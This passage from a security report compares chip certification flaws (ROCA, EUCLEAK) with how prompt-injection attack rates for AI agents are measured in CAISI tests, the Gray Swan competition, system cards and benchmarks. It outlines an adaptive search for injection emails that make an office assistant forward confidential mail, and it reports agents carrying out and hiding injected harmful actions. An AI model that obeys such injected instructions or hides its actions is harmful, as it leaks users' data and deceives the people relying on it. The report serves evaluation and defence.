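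Evaluators have limited time to search for attacks. ENISA expects testing to take about three person-months for a new chip, once the initial vulnerability analysis is done, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. A laboratory can depart from these figures if it gives reasons. Evaluators who find a promising attack can estimate how long the rest of it would take instead of completing it, as long as their measurements support the estimate.

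A clean result therefore means that nobody found an easy enough attack in the time available. FMV, the Swedish authority that runs the national scheme, explains in its guidance on reporting residual vulnerabilities that evaluators typically do not recognise those that need very high attack potential, so they are required to report only those in the next category above the one they tested for.

### How evaluators score an attack

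Evaluators score each attack in two phases. In the identification phase, an attacker finds the attack and shows that it works. In the exploitation phase, someone with written instructions repeats it on another unit. Points depend on the time, expertise, product knowledge, number of samples and equipment needed. The identification score also counts any special samples that let the attacker choose or learn the secrets inside. Equipment generally counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs between €10,000 and €200,000, and bespoke if it costs more.

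Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of an attacker who extracts an AES encryption key from a secure chip through statistical analysis. The points in this example match those in ENISA's current table.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under one month | 3 | Under one day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
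| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points. A chip's rating depends on the lowest-scoring attack that succeeds against it. A score of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. If no successful attack scores lower than this one, the chip passes at AVA_VAN.4 and fails at AVA_VAN.5.

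Six of the 26 points come from "critical" knowledge, which is design information that only a few teams inside the manufacturer can see. If that information became public, the same attack would score 20 and the chip would resist only basic attackers. Assigning the points also involves judgement. The developer can challenge them before certification, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

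### ROCA

In 2017, researchers showed that an Infineon software library had been producing weak RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to work out the two primes. Infineon's library did not choose them freely. Each prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed product of small primes, and only k and a are random. This made key generation faster, but it greatly reduced the number of possible primes and left a pattern in the public key that anyone could detect. Coppersmith's method, an established mathematical technique, could then recover the primes for common key lengths. The attacker needed computing power and the public key, which people share freely, but did not need the chip.

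The flaw, named ROCA, affected chips with high-level certificates. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) automatically linked 16 Common Criteria certificates to it and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Estonia's national identity cards used an affected chip. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. A memo sent to EU members in June had named two affected products and a company that integrated the chips, but not Infineon.

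At least two of the chip certificates explicitly included the RSA library, so the faulty code was part of the certified product. Common Criteria does not judge the inherent strength of cryptographic algorithms, but the fault was in how Infineon generated RSA keys, not in RSA itself. The next major flaw in Infineon's chips was more clearly within the scope of certification.

### EUCLEAK

The YubiKey 5 is a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they sign in to a website. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy the secret key from one. The fault was in an Infineon cryptographic library that the company had used in its security chips for about 14 years.

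When someone signs in, the device signs a message from the website using a method called ECDSA. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret number k, derives a public number r from it and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

In this formula, h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. An attacker can see r, s and h. Anyone who also learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key:

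d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Infineon's software found k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. The software first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that random number was too short. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions, worked out the disguised number from the timing of the steps, and recovered the private key. This is a side-channel attack, which extracts a secret from physical effects such as timing, power use or radiation.

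The attacker must have the device, open its case and hold a probe just above the chip for a few minutes while it signs. Roche then took about 24 hours to analyse the measurements, and more engineering could reduce that to under an hour. The basic equipment, including the computer, cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey measurements Roche used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough.

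A thief who wants to go unnoticed also has to repair the case before returning the device, and may need the victim's password. Each website's key requires a separate set of measurements. NinjaLab, the French company where Roche works, advised people to keep using affected devices, because using one still protects against phishing far better than using none.

Finding the flaw was much harder than using it. Nobody can read or choose the private keys inside a YubiKey, so Roche bought a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip and loaded it with known keys. Attacks on the main part of the signature calculation failed, but the time taken to invert k varied surprisingly. The project ran for two years with long pauses, and Roche gave it up in the summer of 2023 and returned to it in early 2024. Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that a team at the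 security company NCC Group reproduced the method in two weeks once it was public.

### Why about 80 evaluations missed it

From 2010 to 2024, the affected chips and library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Those for TPMs, the security chips built into many computers, were at AVA_VAN.4, and the rest were at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level.

The evaluations failed because the evaluators did not search deeply enough. Side channels were in scope, as ENISA's catalogue lists timing, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation as sources of leaks that evaluators must consider. Nobody had excluded the attack by assuming a friendly user or placing the library outside the boundary. The evaluators also had the source code, which Roche did not.

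The scoring table supports this. A rough, unofficial score gives the first attack 5 points for more than a month's work, 5 for an expert, 3 for specialised equipment and 2 for a similar product with known secrets. Repeating the attack adds 3 points for up to a day, 2 for a proficient attacker and 4 for equipment. The total is 24, in the enhanced-basic range. Counting several kinds of expert for the first attack and a full expert for the repeat raises the total to 28. Both totals are below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires, so the chips should have withstood this attacker.

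In the laboratories' defence, Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the ordinary extended Euclidean algorithm, and cites researchers who described it in 2020 as safe, to the best of their knowledge. But researchers had attacked a related version, and a calculation whose timing varies with a secret is an obvious place to look. Still, the evaluators may have noticed the variation and trusted the masking meant to hide the secret.

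The figure of "about 80 evaluations" also probably overstates the number of independent searches. Roche's detailed count shows 77 certificates, many of them renewals, for 19 chip models. Product makers then build on the certified chips, and ENISA tells their evaluators not to use special test samples to repeat the chip's evaluation. This saves a great deal of work, but an error in the chip's evaluation can carry over to the products built on it. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) found that at least a tenth of all Common Criteria products rely on about a dozen certified components.

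Time was probably a factor too. In *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, Svenda (2025), one of the researchers who discovered ROCA, describes laboratories as highly skilled at security testing but without enough time to understand a product fully, even with access to its internal design. Svenda contrasts them with users, who do not know what was tested. A laboratory with three person-months has to divide them among all the attacks in the catalogue, while an outside researcher can spend two years on one calculation that looks odd.

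### The German authority's response

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, had certified many of the affected chips. Its first concern was whether criminals could use the attack to copy German identity documents. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the BSI concluded that they could not, because German identity cards, passports and residence permits did not combine Infineon's chips with its library.

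The BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software and was still analysing other products, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports. The BSI said manufacturers would tell their own customers about updates where necessary, because the chips were parts of complex supply chains. Some products could be updated, while owners of others might have to manage the risk. In the replies heise online published, the BSI did not explain how the evaluations had missed the flaw.

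Infineon fixed the flaw by making the disguising number as long as the numbers used in the signature. It offered Roche a corrected chip to examine, but he declined and left the job to the licensed laboratories, because checking the repair properly required the source code. Existing YubiKeys cannot be updated with new firmware, but their manufacturer had already switched to its own library for devices with firmware 5.7, released in May 2024.

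### Assurance levels and later vulnerabilities

ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because the certificates were so strong, so they are weak evidence of how often higher levels help. Janovsky and colleagues studied this more broadly in *sec-certs*, using 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived). Their software compared product names and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct.

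Researchers found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products. This is a minimum, because their software could match only 684 certificates to products in the database. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The most common types were ordinary programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to check input, and the mix of types was similar to that in open-source software.

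The researchers then compared each product's assurance level with the number of vulnerabilities published while its certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if a higher level always came with fewer vulnerabilities and 0 if there were no such trend.

| Measure of assurance | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
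| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products with higher levels had somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between level and number of vulnerabilities, −0.02, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, although a correlation of −0.34 leaves most of the variation unexplained. It is still some evidence that deeper evaluation helps, and none of the correlations they tested showed that it harms.

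The study cannot show that the evaluation caused the difference, because products at high levels may also be simpler or come from more careful developers. The researchers counted vulnerabilities anywhere in a product, including parts outside the target of evaluation. They excluded smartcards from this analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. A buyer therefore cannot use the figures to judge how much AVA_VAN.5 adds for a chip like Infineon's.

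### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

Developers of defences against prompt injection often repeat the mistake in the lock standards. They collect a fixed set of attack texts, run them against the defence and report how many succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods they adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

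The defences worked in different ways. Some, including Microsoft's Spotlighting and the "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, changed the prompt. Others trained the model to ignore injected instructions or used a separate classifier to detect them. Some gave the model a hidden test, such as a secret word to repeat, and treated failure as a sign that the model was following injected instructions.

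The attackers used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity. Gradient descent uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes to a text make the desired output more likely. Reinforcement learning trains one model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work. Search needs less access, and someone attacking the office assistant could do it like this:

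1. Write an email that tells the assistant to forward messages about the acquisition.
2. Ask another language model for twenty different wordings.
3. Try each on a test copy of the assistant, and note whether it passes the classifier, triggers a mailbox search or produces an outgoing message.
4. Keep the wordings that got furthest, ask for variations on them and repeat.

The search uses each refusal to inform the next attempt, so the defence has to withstand messages that did not exist when its developer tested it. CAISI recommends adaptive tests for this reason.

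An attacker can often subscribe to the same product and practise on that, much as Roche practised on a programmable smartcard before touching a YubiKey. This partly makes up for the feedback an attacker loses if they never see the target assistant's replies. The practice copy won't have the company's own files, settings or extra filters, so some attacks will fail when they reach the real target. Those failures may not matter much to an attacker who can send another email for free.

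A defence can still be useful when attacks on it succeed more than 90 percent of the time. It may stop careless attackers and force capable ones to spend more time, and a product can combine several defences with limits that ordinary software enforces. But EchoLeak got past several layers in Copilot, so adding layers is not enough. An evaluator would have to attack the combination, with knowledge of how each layer works, before concluding that it resists an adaptive attacker.

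### Scoring an attack made of text

Under Common Criteria, evaluators would rate the effort such an attack takes, which is a better test than whether the product stopped a fixed set of messages. But an email attack can score low even when it is hard to find. Suppose an expert spends more than a month, with specialised equipment, finding a message that makes the office assistant forward confidential mail. In ENISA's table, identifying the attack scores 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment. Exploiting it takes a few minutes, no expertise and an ordinary computer, which adds 2 points. The total is 15, below even the basic range.

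A chip attacker with good instructions still needs a probe, a workbench and the victim's device, while someone with a working injection message only has to send copies of it, perhaps to thousands of users of the same assistant. The low score is therefore a reasonable warning. But buyers would also want to know how hard the product was to break, and the score hardly distinguishes one that took an expert a month from one that a teenager could break in an afternoon.

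The table was written for smartcards, and its users know that it fits software badly. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes how an industry group is trying to adapt it. Counting samples makes sense when an attacker may destroy several chips, but is of little use for a remote attack. The method also gives too little weight to attacks that spread easily from one device to many, and barely accounts for attacks with several parts. In one attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, four vulnerabilities each earned only 6 to 8 points for identification, but the attacker needed all of them.

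The general Common Criteria method does not separate identification from exploitation, and it gives up to 19 points for time, so it would give a much higher rating to a message that took six months to find. That rating would depend on how quickly people and machines can find such messages, and AI is making the search faster. A language model can write the variations, run the tests and choose the next attempt, so a person with little expertise can do work that used to need an expert. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic under the time factor, but gives no points for it.

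Another difficulty is that a language model may follow the same message only once in a hundred attempts. For chips, ENISA deals with unreliable attacks partly by counting how many devices the attacker must try. But an attacker can send the office assistant the same message a hundred times, and the table doesn't measure repeated attempts of this kind.

A laboratory could record the effort directly instead of converting it into expertise and equipment. It could report the number of attempts, the feedback it received, the model that wrote the attacks, the amount of computing used and when the first attack succeeded. "No success in 10,000 attempts" would be more informative than "resists moderate attackers" if the report also described the attempts. The laboratory would have to repeat the test when a better attack-writing model appeared, even if the assistant had not changed.

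## What measured attack rates for AI agents show

Testers of AI agents usually summarize their results as an attack success rate. The rate depends on which attacks the tester tried, which channels they used, how often they repeated an attempt and what they counted as a success. A buyer who sees a rate of 0.5 percent may therefore be wrong to conclude that the product is almost safe. For one agent described below, the same results can yield 2 percent or 50 percent, depending on how much weight each channel gets.

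### CAISI's hijacking experiment

An early experiment by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, showed how much measured attack rates depend on the choice of attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has replaced that model many times since, so the rates are out of date.

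CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and some simulated tools. While working, it reads data that contains instructions for a second, malicious task. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. In AgentDojo's own measurements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most resistant models.

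The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on others, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

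CAISI also compared success rates across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and emailing a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57 percent. Running a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the computer, succeeded often. Large-scale data theft succeeded much less often, but one success would matter far more than many harmless emails.

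These figures came from one attempt per attack. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose from 57 to 80 percent.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much larger measurement. It comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with help from AI developers and from the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

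The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent called tools for purposes such as shopping, health care and finance. In 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had a legitimate request, one place where the attacker could write, and one harmful action the attacker tried to make the agent take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

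The attack also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed it. Agents often log their tool calls, but the logs are long and few users read them, so an answer that mentions nothing suspicious is usually enough to hide an attack.

The published rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot round. The models' attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent of about 19,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, at 4.8 percent, followed by computer use at 3.1 percent and coding at 2.5 percent. More capable models were not reliably safer.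 The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on a hard science test was −0.31, which was not statistically significant with 13 models.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and one of its models performed best. However, participants saw the models under random names, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

### What the competition counted

Dziemian and colleagues calculated an overall success rate of 3.2 percent by dividing the 8,648 successes by all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing by only the roughly 68,000 submitted attempts would give 12.8 percent.

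The concealment requirement also lowers the rates, because an attack counts only if the agent's answer hides the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but its answer passed the concealment check in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in about a quarter of the attempts where it carried out the harmful action, which implies that it did so in roughly 2 percent of all attempts, four times its published rate. If an assistant sends a company's acquisition plans to a stranger, admitting it helps but doesn't undo the leak, so the 2 percent figure is more relevant to that company.

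The researchers then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model that was much easier to break, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones can therefore get an excellent result without learning much about the strong model.

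Some attacks needed very little adaptation to work across scenarios and models. One participant wrote a template that told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

The researchers list several limits:

- They asked vendors to switch off separate filters and classifiers, so the rates describe models and not complete products.
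- Most of the models ran without the step-by-step "thinking" that users can often turn on.
- They judged each attack on one run, and many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model.
- The agent had only one turn, so an attacker could not build up an attack over a longer conversation.
- Effort was uneven, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity.

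Participants also knew more than a real attacker normally would, since they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. This is true only in a limited sense, because the rates average over beginners, failed drafts and attacks that worked but were not hidden. A skilled attacker with a good template could succeed much more often than 0.5 percent of the time, even with less information. The researchers advise against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

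### Injection results in system cards

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The figures below date from February to August 2026. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports those for Claude Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figures for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

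| Model | What the developer tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same interface with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
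| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Content supplied through tools | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 differ so much by channel that a single rate for the model would be useless. A buyer who saw only the coding result would expect no successful attacks. If that buyer then used the model to click through web pages, an attacker with 200 attempts would probably succeed even with the safeguards on.

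OpenAI's results show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times as high. The exact ratio is not reliable because the tests may have differed in more than the route of the attack. Still, a gap this large supports the earlier warning against relying on direct tests.

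There are signs of progress. Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.41 percent is lower than the 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, on the same kind of coding test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a closely related model, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Both companies have since released newer models. The card for Claude Fable 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

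A buyer cannot use these figures to rank the companies, because each developer chose its own attacks, tasks and way of counting. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability that someone will break into a real product.

### From one attempt to many

Because an attacker can try again, a buyer needs to know what a rate per attempt means over many attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

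1 − (1 − p)^n

For the lowest rate in the Gray Swan competition, p is 0.005. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent, and it reaches 50 percent after 139 attempts. The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest rates in the competition (0.5 and 8.5 percent) and to GPT-5.6 Sol's rates for direct and indirect attacks (0.05 and 3.77 percent).

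| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a developer cuts the attack success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding, which takes little effort when each attempt is an email.

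A rate of zero also needs care. If the true rate is p, a test with N independent trials produces no successes with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still give a clean result at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

For large N, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

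The office assistant in an earlier example resisted fifty copied injection messages, but by the rule of three, such messages could still succeed up to 6 percent of the time. A clean result in 200 trials leaves an upper bound of 1.5 percent, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A laboratory would need about 600 trials without a successful attack to show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 percent.

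The same reasoning applies to the 24 scenarios in which nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly over all 37 scenarios, each would have received about 320. A scenario with no successes in 320 attempts could still have a true rate of about 0.9 percent.

These bounds account for random variation, but not for a poor choice of attacks. If CAISI had repeated AgentDojo's best attack thousands of times, it would have measured that attack's 11 percent success rate very precisely, but the new attacks would still have succeeded 81 percent of the time.

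### Why attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that one result doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption holds for real attacks. Suppose a laboratory tries a large pool of injection messages on the office assistant and finds an average success rate of 0.5 percent. Suppose also that 99 percent of the messages never work and the remaining 1 percent work half the time. The attacker's chance then depends on how they use the pool:

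- An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has about a 1 percent chance, because the message is probably one that never works.
- An attacker who picks a new message at random for each of the 100 attempts has a 39 percent chance, as the formula predicts.
- An attacker who has practised on their own copy of the assistant and knows which messages work has a 50 percent chance with the first email.

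The published results depart from the formula. With a success rate of 17.8 percent per attempt, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface should have reached 78.6 percent after about 8 attempts, but they took 200. CAISI's experiment shows the same pattern. If all its attacks had succeeded 57 percent of the time, success would have been almost certain within 25 attempts, but the average was only 80 percent. In both cases, this is probably because some attacks work easily while others hardly ever work, however often the tester repeats them. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of repeating a fixed set of attacks.

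In the Gray Swan competition, successful attacks against most models grew roughly in proportion to attempts. But successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. For these two models, the average success rate over the whole competition understates the rate an attacker could expect after that discovery.

Defenders can learn too. A company that notices ten strange emails from one sender can block the eleventh, and a vendor can change a filter after the first report. None of the tests described so far measures how quickly defenders adapt. A hidden attack gives them less to learn from, which is a good reason to test concealment separately.

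Attacks on different customers are also not independent. If a thousand companies use the same assistant with similar settings, an attack message that works at one will probably work at many of the others. A low average success rate could therefore mean months without incident, then a day when one message succeeds at hundreds of companies. This would matter more to an insurer than to a single buyer.

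A developer can avoid much of the guesswork by publishing the measured attack rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with and without safeguards. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 partly does this.

### Errors that raise the rate

All these calculations assume that the tester counted correctly. In an agent test, software plants the attack, runs the agent and decides whether the attacker succeeded. Mistakes in that software can produce believable but wrong results. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found several such mistakes.

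The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to reply to a client, and an injected email tells the assistant to forward confidential messages to a stranger. Both tasks require the function that sends mail, so even if the assistant ignored the injection and replied to the client, this scoring rule would record a successful attack.

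Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs. The attack success rate was 21.7 percent when Shaw checked only the name of the tool, and 1.2 percent when Shaw also checked details such as the recipient's address. Checking only the tool's name had misclassified 53 runs as successful attacks.

Attack rates can also exaggerate the danger when they count written phrases as actions. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source agent framework from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 14,560 runs. In some runs, the injected text only had to make the agent write a particular phrase. In others, it had to make the agent attempt an action such as sending an email or transferring money. A language model judged that the first kind of attack fully succeeded 35.7 percent of the time and the second kind 2.5 percent. The first figure fairly describes how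 easily a stranger can change the text of a summary, but reporting it alone would greatly overstate the risk that an attack leads the agent to transfer money.

### Errors that lower the rate

The benchmark that Shaw audited also failed to deliver most of its attacks. Its software planted the malicious text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. For 39 of the 43 attacks, the field contained something else, so the agent never saw the attack. The software gave no warning and still counted these runs as trials, so this error alone would make almost any agent look safe.

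The errors partly masked each other. The benchmark had reported a rate of 62.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, even though most of the attacks had not reached it. After Shaw corrected the software, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it. Even for unadapted attacks, 43 trials without a success give an upper bound on the success rate of about 7 percent by the rule of three, or 8.2 percent by the slightly more cautious method that Shaw uses.

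An incompetent agent can also look safe. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten of Shaw's simplest tool tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. It could not forward email even if an attacker told it to, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

Shaw's audit covers one benchmark, so it can't show how common these errors are. The benchmark had saved only overall percentages, with no record of what each agent had read and done, and Shaw found the errors only by comparing the source code with the test data. An assessor who receives a vendor's attack success rate without the records of individual runs would have no way to find such errors.

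Simplifying an attack can also lower the measured success rate. Ying and colleagues hid instructions in Unicode characters that a human reader cannot see. The attack succeeded in 25.5 percent of runs when they put the content in a real file, which the software had to open and convert, but never when they supplied it as plain text. A laboratory that pastes a document's text into a prompt, instead of having the agent open the file, would miss this attack.

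Language models used to judge whether attacks succeeded can also make mistakes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its model judge's decisions with human judgements. The model missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied with the attack. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge's error rate on ordinary runs is probably lower. A majority vote among three different models agreed much better with the human judges.

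Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of the 19 models in the same study, 3.2 percent. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of robustness, because many of the model's runs hit the study's spending limit before finishing.

### The channels in LivePI and INFUSE

Even a carefully counted rate applies only to the channels that the testers used. INFUSE tests agents that work through a command line, as many programmers' assistants do. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tests OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers and connect to mail, chat and other services. For the test, the agent ran on a real server with live test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. The table compares the two benchmarks by the channels listed at the start, plus group chat.

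| Channel | LivePI | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Live Gmail account | Email text, but no live mailbox |
| Group chat | WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack | Not tested |
| Web pages | Public tutorial posts | Network responses |
| Files | Local document, code repositories | File names and contents, settings, archives, repository data |
| Tool descriptions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tool outputs | Only when carrying one of the channels above | Terminal output, error messages, logs |
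| Stored memory | Not tested | Not tested |
| Other agents | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither benchmark is enough to assess the office assistant. LivePI comes closer because it uses a working mailbox, but passing both would leave three of the assistant's channels untested. Memory is especially hard to test because the tester has to plant a false note in one session and look for its effect in another.

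Zhao and colleagues tested five models on LivePI's 169 attack cases. The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks through email succeeded 2 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the model, while those through group chat succeeded every time with every model.

The researchers traced the chat result partly to OpenClaw's software. The software labeled messages from group members as user requests, but labeled mail and web pages as tool results, so the model received a stranger's instruction as if its user had given it. Replacing the model made no difference, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

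The overall rate also depends heavily on how many cases each channel contributes. With Claude Opus 4.6, 18 of the 169 attacks succeeded, or about 11 percent: all 15 through group chat, 2 of 4 through code repositories, 1 of 50 through email and none of the 100 through documents and web posts. A company that never connects the agent to a group chat could exclude those 15 cases, leaving 3 successes in 154, or about 2 percent. Giving each of LivePI's seven channels equal weight would raise the rate to 50 percent, because three of the seven are chat services. All three rates are correct, but a buyer needs the results for each channel to work out which is closest to their own situation.

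Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters incoming text and checks each tool call against fixed rules. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped all 169 attacks and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. The researchers wrote some of the rules for the resources that these attacks target, and they do not claim that the defence protects against attacks in general.

INFUSE is larger, with 40 tasks, 56 kinds of attack and 26,220 runs without added defences. The average attack success rate across its 19 models was 19.6 percent according to the language-model judge, and 15.4 percent according to programs that looked for evidence such as altered files. All the main tests used one simple harness. The most useful result for a buyer is that only 22 percent of the successful attacks retested in two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, still worked. Nguyen and colleagues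 repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in the simple harness, and 102 succeeded again.

This is partly good news for the commercial products, but the researchers repeated only attacks that had already succeeded in the simple harness. They didn't try the attacks that had failed there, some of which might have worked in Claude Code or Codex CLI. A company that moves the same model to a different harness therefore needs a new measurement, because the old rate may be too high or too low.

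## Certificates for products that keep changing

A Common Criteria certificate, like a measured attack rate, applies only to the tested version and configuration. As vendors release new versions and customers change settings, the certificate gradually stops describing the product people use.

Slow evaluations make this worse. According to *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), Common Criteria certification takes six months to a year on average. One practitioner interviewed for the paper said a release is "years old by the time certification is obtained". Another, at a telecommunications equipment company, said monthly releases of cloud products would not fit the timetable.

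### Nine classes of evaluation failure

In October 2026, Patel sorted the recurring failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes, covering the period from the first document to the years after certification.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary takes in too much, omits what customers use, or leaves too many security functions to the environment |
| Protection profile | The product lacks something the profile requires |
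| Requirements | The product behaves differently from its security target |
| Evidence | Documents or test records don't support the verdict |
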